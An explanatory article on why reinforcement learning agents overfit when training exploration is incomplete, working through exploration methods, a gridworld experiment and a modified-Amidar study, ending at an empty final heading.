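# Incomplete exploration and overfitting in reinforcement learning

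## What a reinforcement learning agent sees and misses during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. The agent's actions determine what it experiences, and so what data it learns from. In a large environment it experiences only a small part of what could happen, and it can do well in that part while acting erratically elsewhere. Researchers say an agent has overfitted when it has learned rules that fit its training experience but fail outside it. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that has trained on typical road surfaces and then has to cross a newly paved road. If the car drives erratically there, it has not learned a general way of driving, however well it drove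 before. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists the fact that an agent cannot fully explore a large environment as one of the field's root problems.

### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a video game, the state would therefore include the position and speed of everything that moves. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may be random, and π(a|s) is the probability that an agent following policy π takes action a in state s.

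One run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many agents learn estimates of the Q-values and have no separate policy. They act greedily, which means that in each state they take the action with the highest estimate.

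A policy also settles where the agent spends its time. Let h(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and let η(s) be the average number of steps per episode that the agent spends there. It can be in s only because the episode began there or because it came from some earlier state s̄, so

η(s) = h(s) + Σ η(s̄) π(a|s̄) p(s|s̄, a),

where the sum runs over all earlier states and actions and p is the probability of the move. Dividing each η(s) by the total over all states gives the share of time spent in s. These shares make up the on-policy distribution. The policy π stands inside the formula, so a change of policy changes the data from which the agent learns its next policy.

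In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image classifiers, the model's outputs don't affect which training examples it gets next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that supervised learning usually assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still gets the same next photograph. But a reinforcement learning agent that always turns left at a junction never finds out what lies to the right, so any low estimate it has of that route's value stays the same.

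Because an agent's choices determine what data it collects, the standard check for overfitting, testing on data held back from training, is also unreliable. If an engineer withholds a tenth of the agent's recorded experience, that tenth still comes only from places where the agent chose to go. Witty and colleagues point out that such a test measures only how well the agent uses data once it has them. An agent could pass after seeing a very small subset of the states.

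### Random steps and rewards for novelty

Exploration means choosing actions to learn about the environment and not only to collect reward. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent takes an action at random, and otherwise it follows its current policy:

π_ε(a|s) = (1 − ε) π(a|s) + ε/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each action that the agent does not favour has a probability of 0.025 at each step. A path that needs five particular departures in a row comes up about once in a hundred million attempts. The agent therefore sees its favoured route and a thin band around it.

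A combination lock shows how slow random exploration can be. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, with two possible moves at each point, and a wrong move sends it back to the beginning. An agent that moves at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average. One that remembers which moves it has tried, and returns each time to the first untried one, needs at most 230. Each move added to the lock roughly doubles the random agent's average. Korkmaz cites a 2003 proof by Kakade that ε-greedy methods may take exponentially long to explore a state space, and notes that most current deep reinforcement learning algorithms (those with many-layered neural networks) still use exploration about as simple as this. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) observe in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that such methods fail to explore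 efficiently in some tasks but perform well in many others, and that practitioners often choose them because they are simple.

The main alternative is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for doing what the agent has seldom done. In a common form, which Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, set out, the agent learns from

R̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + β/√N(s, a),

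where R is the ordinary reward, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has already tried action a in state s, and the coefficient β sets how much novelty is worth. The bonus is β after one try, a tenth of that after 100 and a hundredth after 10,000. The square root comes from statistics: the likely error of an average over N random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about that action. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains the advantage over random steps. The agent leaves alone those actions that promise neither much reward nor much reduction in uncertainty. And because the bonus counts as reward, it also raises the value of the states that lead to it, so that an agent can set out on a long walk towards a place it hardly knows.

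Counting visits works only where states recur. If the state is a camera image, almost every state is new, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues proposed the pseudo-count as a substitute in 2016. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a pseudo-count goes up by one with each visit to a state, as a true count does, but may also go up when the agent visits similar states. The method therefore depends on which states it treats as similar. If it groups two situations that require different actions, visiting the first will mark the second as familiar before the agent has encountered it.

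A good exploration bonus should track epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from uncertainty caused by chance in the environment. An agent that cannot tell the two apart may keep returning to a random event, such as a dice roll, because it stays unpredictable however often the agent observes it.

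### Why no agent visits everything

Better exploration helps a great deal in the combination lock, which has 20 states, but much less when the state has many parts. If a state consists of k yes-or-no features that vary independently, such as whether each of k doors is open, there are 2ᵏ states, which is about a thousand for 10 features, a million for 20 and 1.1 × 10¹² for 40. Kirk and colleagues report that Procgen, a set of video games that researchers often use to test generalization, has a standard training budget of 25 million steps. Even if every step reached a new state, which no real agent comes near, the agent would visit only about one in 44,000 of the possible states with 40 features. Each additional feature doubles the number of states, so the agent would need twice as many steps to visit the same fraction of them. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, according to lecture slides from McGill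 University (2022).

This arithmetic rules out complete coverage, where coverage is the share of reachable states, or of state-action pairs, that the training data contain. The agent may still succeed, because in real environments many combinations of features never occur and many features have no bearing on what to do. If the right action depends on only three of the 40 features, there are eight cases to learn, and a few thousand varied states would probably be enough. But the states on a fixed route are not varied. Features that are unrelated in the wider environment may occur together all along that route, and the agent then cannot tell which of them matters. If it picks the wrong one, it has learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right action that holds only in the training data. The number of states visited therefore matters less than whether they vary in ways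 that separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

### Why behaviour in unvisited states is unconstrained

Deep reinforcement learning replaces a table of values with a neural network, which takes in a state and gives out an estimate for each action. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer D, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

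L(θ) = average over (s, a, r, s′) in D of [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Each stored step records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, estimated with an older copy θ⁻ of the weights. The last term is the current estimate. Training pulls the estimate towards the target at every state and action in D.

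A state-action pair that is not in D contributes nothing to this average. Two networks can agree on every stored step and have the same loss, yet disagree completely about a state that the agent never visited. In a table, the entry for such a state would keep its initial value, but every update to a network changes weights that all states share, so the output for an unvisited state shifts during training as a by-product of fitting the others. Its final value depends on the network's structure, its random starting weights and how the new state resembles the old ones. This value is often a sensible extrapolation, which an agent needs in order to play a game with more states than it has had training steps, but the loss does not measure whether it is correct.

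Training teaches the agent only a little more about rarely visited states than about states it never visits. The McGill University slides give the natural measure of error for a value function as an average weighted by the time the agent spends in each state. A state that takes up one step in a million gets a millionth of the weight, so the network can be badly wrong about it with almost no effect on the average. The same holds for methods that adjust the policy directly, since they also average over the states that the agent's own behaviour leads to.

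Unvisited state-action pairs enter the formula only through the target. The action a′ with the highest estimated value in s′ may be one the agent has never tried there, and its arbitrary value then becomes part of what the network learns about s. For this reason, Weltevrede and colleagues warn that exploration can introduce inaccurate targets.

A small error in a value can cause a large error in behaviour, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, however small the margin. Take again the agent that is 15 steps from a reward of 1, this time in a corridor. A step towards the reward is worth 0.860. A step away adds two steps to the route, one out and one back, so it is worth 0.843. If the network's estimate is 0.01 too low for the right step and 0.01 too high for the wrong one, the agent steps away. Even if its estimates in the next square are accurate, it only steps back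 and then away again. It never reaches the reward, so the error in one square reduces its return from 0.860 to 0.

More generally, if every estimate is within e of the best achievable Q-value, a greedy choice loses at most 2e at any one step, and the discounted losses over an episode add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200e, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 2. That is more than the whole reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

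An agent that goes back and forth during training because it overestimates an action's value tends to break out of the loop. It receives no reward, so its estimate falls until another action's estimate is higher. A greedy agent does not correct estimates that are too low, because it does not try those actions again and gets no evidence that it was wrong. This is why the agent should explore during training. After training stops, it corrects neither kind of error.

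### Families of environments and hidden information

So far the agent has trained and acted in one MDP. Often it has to cope with a family of them, such as the levels of a game or a set of houses that a robot must clean. The model for this is the contextual MDP: a family of related MDPs in which the context, for example the number from which the game generates a level, is fixed at the start of each episode and does not change until the end. The agent trains on some contexts and then faces others. Kirk and colleagues define the generalization gap as the difference between the two results:

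gap = expected return in the training contexts − expected return in the test contexts

A large gap between training and test returns is a sign of overfitting, but a small gap does not necessarily mean the agent performs well. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly in the training and test contexts. Jiang and colleagues make the same point, and Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at the return in the test contexts and using the gap as a supplement.

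In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door may occur in many places, each of which may call for a different action. A contextual MDP is also a POMDP if the agent cannot observe the context, since two levels can look alike but behave differently. Hidden information makes the agent's task harder, and the agent may need to remember past observations. But the argument about the loss did not depend on hidden information, and an agent that observes everything relevant to its decision can still have learned nothing about its current state.

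### Two shortages

When a trained agent fails in an unfamiliar state, it helps to know whether the agent could have reached that state in training. Witty and colleagues divide all states into three sets: on-policy states, which the trained policy visits; off-policy states, which it does not visit but some other policy could; and unreachable states, which no policy could reach from the starting points used in training. They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The upper left corner is unreachable, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal. To test an agent in unreachable states, an experimenter has to alter the environment, as Witty and colleagues did by making a small change to the video game Amidar.

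These sets describe what a policy can do, not what happened in training. An agent may have visited an off-policy state early in training, when it still behaved differently. A state can also be reachable in principle but too hard to reach in practice, such as the end of a long combination lock for an agent that moves at random.

The division separates two causes of failure that are easy to confuse. One is too little exploration within the training environments, where the agent could have reached a state but visited it too rarely or never. More or better exploration can fix this without new environments. Weltevrede and colleagues note that a policy that acts optimally in every reachable state must also do so in any test that starts from one of them, even if the agent only uses a table of values. They doubt that "generalization" is the best word for such a success, and Witty and colleagues have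 the same reservation about an agent that has simply visited every state.

The other cause is too few training environments. An agent that trains on 200 levels never sees any others, however thoroughly it explores those 200. To do well on new levels, it must either train on more levels or learn something from the 200 that carries over. Jiang and colleagues explain that with an infinite supply of training environments, the challenge is to learn good policies for all of them efficiently, while a finite supply adds the challenge of handling environments the agent has never seen.

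In practice the shortages interact. An agent that explores its 200 levels widely sees more varied states, and may be less likely to rely on a spurious correlation that fails in new levels. Exploration can therefore help in unreachable states too, but only indirectly and without a guarantee like the one for reachable states. Designers can't tell from a good score on new levels alone which shortage they have reduced.

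Experiments differ in whether they test incomplete exploration or a shortage of training environments. An agent that trains from one corner of a grid and is tested from another could have walked to the second corner during training, so a failure there suggests incomplete exploration. In Go, the board and rules never change, so the agent could also have reached any strange position from a real game during training. Procgen trains agents on 200 levels and tests them on new ones, so it mainly measures the effect of having too few environments.

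## A five-by-five grid with a new starting square

Jiang and colleagues built a test of incomplete exploration that is small enough to follow by hand. Their agent moves on a five-by-five grid and keeps its Q-values in a table, so no neural network can have caused the result. It trains from the top left corner, (0,0), and the goal is the top right corner, (4,0). It can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into the edge. The move that reaches the goal gives a reward of 2, and every other move gives a reward of -0.04. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 250 moves. For the test, the experimenters start the agent in the bottom left corner, (0,4), and let it take the action with the highest Q-value in every square. Nothing else changes, and the agent always observes which square it is in.

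The best training route is four moves along the top row, for a return of 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. From the bottom left corner, the agent needs eight moves, for a return of 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72. An agent that never finds the goal gets −250 × 0.04 = −10. Few returns fall between −10 and 1.08, because the table no longer changes during the test. Ties aside, an agent that revisits a square repeats its earlier action and loops until time runs out. A successful agent therefore enters no square twice, so it makes at most 24 moves and gets at least 2 − 23 × 0.04 = 1.08.

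One of the best test routes goes up the left column to (0,0) and then along the top row. An agent that has mastered the training task already has the second half of this route in its table. It only needs to learn that "up" is the best move in each of the four squares below its old starting point.

### How the table fills

After each move, Q-learning changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

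The bracket holds the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Jiang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05/√t at time step t. The table has 96 entries to learn, one for each of the four actions in each of the 24 squares other than the goal. The reward enters the table in a square beside the goal and spreads backwards one square at a time, only along moves the agent makes.

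The correct value of a square d moves from the goal is 2.4 × 0.9^(d−1) − 0.4, which comes to 1.35 at the training start and 0.75 at the test start. The gap in value between correct and incorrect moves also shrinks with distance. In the bottom left corner, "up" and "right" are each worth 0.748, and walking into the wall is worth 0.633.

Suppose the table starts with zeros. Until the agent finds the goal, the step cost gives every move it tries a slightly negative entry. Untried moves, still at zero, then look better, so even an agent that never acts at random tries them. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that a penalty on every action, or a change in the initial values, makes the problem of finding a goal tractable. Earlier work had concluded that reinforcement learning without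 prior knowledge needs at least exponential time to do this. Lim and DeJong likewise found that optimistic initial Q-values can speed up learning exponentially. The step cost of 0.04 therefore gives every agent on the grid some help finding the goal.

That help ends once the top row has positive values. A greedy agent then goes right every time, and only a random move takes it down. From (0,1), a move up leads back to the start, which has a high value, so the entry for that move becomes positive after one try. One row further down, the target for "up" is −0.04 plus 0.9 times the highest entry in (0,1), which is negative until that entry passes 0.044. By step 10,000 the learning rate has fallen to 0.0005, and an agent that has not yet learned the entry for "up" in (0,1) would need to make that move at least 77 times to raise the entry above 0.044.

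Until then, every move the agent has tried in (0,2) has a negative entry, and the move it has tried least usually has the highest of the four. That may be the move into the wall. During training this does no lasting harm, because each bump lowers the entry until another move has a higher one. During the test the table is frozen, so if the move into the wall has the highest entry, the agent repeats it until the episode ends.

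An ε-greedy agent also rarely gets that far down. If the table favours other moves throughout the left column, an agent with ε = 0.1 makes each move down with a probability of 0.025 and goes straight from (0,0) to (0,4) in about 0.4 of every million episodes. With ε = 0.9, the probability per move is 0.225, and the direct descent happens in about 2.6 of every 1,000 episodes. Less direct paths add to both figures.

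### The UCB rule

The rival method uses the same table and the same update but chooses its training moves differently. In state s it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t counts the steps since training began, N(s, a) counts the tries of each action as before, and c sets the strength of the bonus. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound": the bonus allows for how far the true value might lie above the estimate. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action and grows slowly while it neglects one, so the agent never gives up on an action for good. The rule comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which are choice problems with a single state. Jiang and colleagues note that their simple extension to many states loses the bandit rule's guarantee and works more like a count-based bonus.

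Unlike the novelty bonus that counts as reward, the UCB bonus affects only the choice of the next move and never enters the table, so an unexplored corner does not attract the agent from a distance. The agent only evens out how often it tries each move in the squares it passes through.

That is enough on a grid this small. The best value of c in the experiment was 45. With that value, at step 10,000, an action tried 100 times has a bonus of 13.7, and one tried 25 times has a bonus of 27.3. Since no correct Q-value is above 2, the counts determine almost every choice. In (0,0), the agent moves down about as often as it moves right, even after it has found the best route. It therefore reaches the left column early, while the learning rate is still fairly high, and keeps returning to it.

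These trips don't help the agent in the training task. One step down and back adds two moves and lowers the total reward by 0.08. An agent normally gives up reward in this way to gain information that leads to better actions later, as Langford explains in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Here the agent has already found the best training route, so the information helps only if the starting square changes.

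### Results

Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each method, with ε from 0 to 0.9 and c from 5 to 50. They ran each setting 100 times, for 1,000 episodes a run, and compared the methods at the settings with the highest average test return. All the methods quickly learned the best training route. In the test, ε-greedy Q-learning had the worst average return and the highest variance, while UCB reliably found the best route, with negligible variance between runs.

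The high variance is consistent with the all-or-nothing returns. If nine runs in ten took the best test route and the tenth looped, the average return would be 0.55 and the standard deviation 3.5, about twice the return of a perfect run. A low average on this test therefore probably reflects complete failure in a minority of runs more than a slight loss in all of them.

Choosing settings by their test results favoured ε-greedy, if anything, because its performance depended heavily on ε, while UCB did well over a wide range of c. The best ε was 0.9, the highest value that Jiang and colleagues tried, so an agent that moved entirely at random during training might have done better still. The length of training also mattered. With any ε above 0, the agent would eventually try every move in every square often enough to correct its table, but 1,000 episodes were too few for it to do so reliably.

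Policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, performed better than ε-greedy Q-learning but worse than UCB. Sarsa(λ), which learns Q-values but updates the whole trajectory at once, beat both policy gradient and ε-greedy Q-learning, even though it used the same ε-greedy exploration as the latter. It still did worse than UCB, and its results varied much more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that whole-trajectory updates carry the reward back to rarely visited squares as soon as the agent completes one good route, whereas Q-learning has to pass through the same squares repeatedly. If so, ε-greedy Q-learning did poorly partly because it learned slowly from its visits to those squares, and not only because it visited them too rarely.

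They also consider whether UCB succeeds because better exploration speeds up training and better training carries over to the test. UCB did learn the training task faster, but this explanation assumes that the agent learns representations that carry over to new situations, and a tabular agent learns none. Both methods also ended training with the best possible return, so a difference in training success cannot explain the difference in the test.

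### Why random exploration can take exponentially long

*Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from the Technion, divides exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. Undirected methods, such as ε-greedy, add randomness to the choice of action in the current state. Directed methods steer the agent toward interesting parts of the environment, for example by recording how often it has visited each state.

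The combination lock is a chain of n states in which any wrong move sends the agent back to the beginning. The gap between random and directed exploration grows quickly with n. An agent that chooses at random between two moves succeeds in an attempt with probability 2⁻ⁿ and needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. A directed agent that remembers which moves it has tried needs at most n(n + 3)/2 steps, because discovering a mistake at the i-th state takes i steps and the final run takes n. For a chain of 50 states, the directed agent needs at most 1,325 steps, while the random agent needs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ on average, which would take 71 years at a million steps a second.

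An ε-greedy agent is even less likely to reach the end of the chain if it has learned from a small reward near the beginning to prefer the wrong action. It then makes each correct move with probability ε/2, so with ε = 0.1 it completes a chain of ten moves about once in 10¹³ attempts.

An agent that moves purely at random visits all 25 squares fairly soon, because a wrong move sets it back by one square and not to the start, as it would in a chain of this kind. For a trained ε-greedy agent, wherever its table favours moves back towards the top row, each further row down requires another random move, and the chance of going k rows straight down is (ε/4)ᵏ. Successful training thus turns a grid that is easy to explore into something like a chain. A high ε can overcome four rows, but the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the distance from the favoured route.

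### How visits limit accuracy

Jiang and colleagues back up the experiment with a theoretical result by Li and colleagues on the sample complexity of Q-learning, meaning the number of steps it needs to get every entry of a table approximately right. Let μ be the share of its time that the agent spends on the state-action pair it tries least, and let m be the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the agent's whereabouts to stop depending on where it began. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, every Q-value is within e of the correct one, with high probability, after

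1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵e²) + m/(μ(1 − γ)) steps.

Both terms contain 1/μ, so if an agent takes its least-used action half as often and the mixing time stays the same, the bound doubles. UCB raises the lowest counts, which raises μ, so it should need fewer steps than ε-greedy to make the whole table accurate enough for the agent to use from any starting square.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the table's accuracy near the training start, when it is wrong elsewhere, to the resets. Each episode puts the agent back in (0,0), so it spends more of its time near there. Following Kearns and Singh, they then drop from the analysis all state-action pairs whose share of the agent's time is below some threshold. This leaves a smaller problem, a sub-MDP, with a higher μ. If the best training route lies entirely within the sub-MDP, the agent can learn that route long before the rest of the table is right. On the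 grid, the sub-MDP only needs to include the top row. If the least-tried action there takes up one step in 100, and the least-tried action elsewhere one in 100,000, the first term of the bound is a thousand times smaller for the top row than for the whole grid.

The argument supports a prediction about the direction of the effect, but not its size. To be sure of the right move in the bottom left corner, the agent needs errors below about 0.057, half the margin there. With e = 0.05 and equal visits to all 96 pairs, the first term alone is 3.8 billion steps, but no run in the experiment could last longer than 250,000. The theorem also assumes a fixed exploration policy and unending experience, whereas the agent's policy changes as it learns and its episodes end. Jiang and colleagues treat the unending version as a stand-in for the real task.

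### Recovering from mistakes

Jiang and colleagues argue that the grid illustrates a common problem, even though few designers would train an agent in one corner and then start it in another. In harder environments, an agent often ends up in poor states that simple exploration seldom reached in training. They compare this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from one. A small error takes the program into an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. If an agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can never recover, it completes a 100-step route only 37% of the time. If it can recover from each slip in two steps, it completes the route every time, with about two extra steps on average.

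DAgger addresses the problem by letting the program act and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Jiang and colleagues see exploration as similar, since it also provides experience of situations that would otherwise be rare. But an exploring agent has no expert to tell it the right action, so it must visit those states repeatedly to learn the action from rewards.

The second grid, which is seven by seven, directly tests whether an agent can recover after being knocked off its route. The agent starts from (0,3) in both training and test, and the goal is at (4,2). In training the air is still, and the best route takes five moves. In the test, a gust of wind blows the agent two squares down with a probability of 40%. If a gust can strike at every move, the agent has only an 8% chance of making five moves without one. The methods compared much as they had on the first grid, although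 the wind lowered the best achievable return and made every method's results more variable. An agent blown off course from a familiar start is closer to how a deployed system would meet an unusual state. Exploring in still air was enough to prepare it, because the right response to a gust is to head for the goal from wherever the agent lands.

### Whether a table can generalize

A table treats every square as unrelated to every other, so giving the squares random names would not have changed the results. One could object that a table therefore cannot generalize at all, and that the test only checks whether the agent has visited certain squares. Weltevrede and colleagues class the first grid as a test of success in reachable states, which they doubt should be called "generalization".

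The objection is right about the word "generalization", at least in its usual sense of handling what one has never encountered. Jiang and colleagues use a different definition, under which an algorithm generalizes better if it earns a higher test return after the same amount of training. They deliberately used a table to show that poor test results can occur even when there is no representation to learn. But besides visiting the squares, the agent must have tried the right moves often enough for the value of the goal to propagate back to the new starting square. The success of Sarsa(λ) suggests that this depends on the learning rule as well as on exploration.

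One could also object that the training and test starts come from different distributions, so failure is no surprise. Jiang and colleagues reply in a footnote to the published version that one could treat both starts as draws from a single mixture and the observations would still hold. This reply works if the designer draws one start and keeps it throughout training. If each episode drew a new start with equal probability, the agent would begin about half of the episodes in the bottom left corner, and the difficulty would largely disappear.

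The grid shows that an agent can observe everything relevant, earn the best possible return in training and still fail from a square it could have reached in four moves. It also shows that changing exploration alone can prevent this failure, without new training environments. It cannot show how exploration affects performance in states that no training episode could reach, because that requires an agent that applies what it learns in one state to others. It also cannot show that the remedy works at scale, because UCB had to keep counts for only 96 entries. In an environment where states almost never recur, the counts stay near zero. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which replaces the counts with a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

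## Amidar with one small change to the board

Unlike a table, a neural network might generalize to states that no training episode could reach. Witty and colleagues tested this in 2018 with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores points the first time it crosses each line segment. Five enemies move along the same lines, and the episode ends when one of them touches the player. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values from the pixels on the screen. DQNs are old technology now, but Witty and colleagues wrote in the 2021 journal version that they began the modern era of deep reinforcement learning.

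The agent can observe almost everything relevant, because it receives the current screen image and the three before it, which together show where everything is and which way it is moving. The game is also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. But each of the board's 88 line segments can be filled (already crossed) or unfilled, which allows up to 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, patterns. The agent trained for about 50 million actions, so even if every action had produced a new pattern, it would have seen only one in 6 × 10¹⁸. In fact, one pass over the board goes through at most 89 patterns, from no segments filled to all 88, and an agent that has settled on a route sees much the same ones every time.

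Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a close copy of Amidar that let them move the player and the enemies and add or fill segments. By default, the enemies follow a timetable that reproduces their movements in Amidar, so their positions depend only on how many steps have passed. An experimenter can therefore build states that the agent cannot have met. For example, no policy can produce a board with one filled segment and everything else in its starting position, because every segment starts unfilled and the enemies move while the player fills one. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the study, Witty, Lee and colleagues base this guarantee on the game's determinism.

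### Tests away from the usual route

Witty and colleagues judge an agent by two conditions. Let v̂(s) be the agent's estimate of the value of state s, v_π(s) the expected return it actually gets from there with its policy π, and v*(s) the best that any policy could get. The agent does well in a set of states if, in every one of them,

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β,

where δ and β are small numbers. The first condition requires accurate estimates and the second requires good play. Witty and colleagues call success in on-policy states repetition, success in off-policy states interpolation and success in unreachable states extrapolation. (For interpolation and extrapolation they apply the conditions to the Q-value of every action.) Testing an agent in the game it trained on, as most researchers did, measures only repetition.

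To get off-policy states, the researchers had four people play 30 games each and took 675 states from those games as starting points for the agent. They also had the agent take over games begun by differently trained agents, and made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own games. These interventions came after 100 to 900 steps.

To create unreachable states, the researchers changed the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a vertical segment, filled one to four segments, or started the player from a random place not right beside an enemy. They chose the details at random, whereas an adversarial attack searches for pixel changes that will mislead a network.

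A low score on a changed board could mean that the changed game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change. These agents earned 94% of the original agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90% with random starts, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy, so good play was possible in all four cases. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that agent probably trained badly, and its score is a poor measure of what was achievable.

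### An agent that stands still

In an example illustrated by Witty and colleagues, one filled segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent closer to completing the board. Filled segments and random starts hurt performance most overall. In these tests the agent mostly stood still, and it often failed to cross a single segment before the episode ended. Yet the change was visible on the screen and removed at most four of the 88 segments from which the agent could score.

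The Amidar agent behaves like the Q-learning agent that walked into a wall on the five-by-five grid. While the Amidar agent stands still, little changes on the screen apart from the enemies, so the same action is likely to keep the highest estimated value.

Witty and colleagues also compared the activity of the network's last layer in test states and training states. The agent did worst where the two differed most, as they did with filled segments and random starts. The network therefore represented the changed boards in a way unlike anything from training, rather than as familiar boards, and its Q-values for them were wrong.

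The agent always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors on its normal route were small and roughly symmetrical around zero. One likely reason is that its estimate for a state is the highest of five noisy Q-values, which tends to be too high, and training corrects this only in states the agent visits. If all five actions are equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is 1.16σ too high on average.

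The agent's failure also contributes to the overestimate. Amidar gives no negative rewards, so the value of a state cannot fall below zero. If the agent stands still until an enemy reaches it, its actual return is zero, so any positive estimate is too high.

Across the tests, larger overestimates went with lower rewards. Witty and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge the value of a state. That is plausible, but part of the correlation comes from how they measured the overestimate. The overestimate is v̂(s) − v_π(s), and v_π(s) falls when the agent earns less, so a network that gave every state the same value would produce the same pattern. They also divided each test's average overestimate by its reward, which strengthens the correlation further.

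### Remedies

Witty and colleagues adapted three remedies for overfitting from supervised learning: more data, more varied data and a smaller model. They provided more data by training the agent for longer, which raised its reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it on changed boards. Versions of the network saved before training converged did a little better on those boards than the final version.

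Smaller networks helped somewhat. Halving the fully connected layers, which turn the processed image into Q-values, helped the most. Removing one of the three convolutional layers, which process the image, also helped, particularly when the experimenters had changed the enemies.

More varied training data helped most. In a method called exploring starts, the agent takes 30 or 50 random actions at the beginning of each training episode before its usual ε-greedy exploration. With 50 random actions, the agent beat the baseline in every condition and earned almost twice as much reward in the tests with human starts and in all the unreachable tests. With a shifted enemy, it did almost as well as the agent trained on shifted enemies.

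In their list of main findings, Witty and colleagues nevertheless call the effects of training time, network size and exploration "minor and sometimes counterintuitive". That fits training time but not exploring starts, which recovered most of the reward that seems to have been achievable in the shifted-enemy test. When an agent has lost nine tenths of its reward, though, doubling its score only brings it back to a fifth of the original. The detailed results support a stronger conclusion about exploring starts than the list gives, but only for one game.

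### How exploration can help in unreachable states

Exploring starts cannot have worked by taking the agent to the test states that no policy can reach. They must have changed how the network responds to unseen states, or what happens in the steps that follow.

Exploring starts most likely helped because they broke up combinations of features that otherwise always occurred together. At step 50 of a normal game, the enemies are always in the same places. An agent with a settled route is usually in the same place too, with the same segments filled, so the network can easily learn spurious correlations. If two of the five actions move the player along its line, 50 random actions typically leave it only four or five moves from the start. The enemies are still in their usual places, but the player is well behind its usual schedule and in a different place each time, so it then meets enemies at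 new points on its route. Shifting an enemy has a similar effect, which may be why exploring starts did so well in that test. *Explore-Go* (2024) makes the related argument that training on more states with the same best action makes a network more likely to ignore the differences between them.

Witty and colleagues point out that an agent in these tests can also later reach states it saw in training and use what it learned there. This can happen if it crosses the segment that the experimenters filled, because the board then has a pattern that ordinary play could have produced. An agent that has seen more of the reachable states has more familiar states to return to. Part of the gain may simply be better play, since the agent with exploring starts also beat the baseline in the unchanged game.

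A further experiment makes it less likely that exploring starts improved how the network processes images. Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps in a version of the game where the enemies moved by a different rule. If exploring starts had taught the frozen layers more useful features, agents trained with exploring starts should have done better after retraining, but they did not consistently do better. The study did not test the remaining explanations against each other.

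### Random starts, sticky actions and memorization

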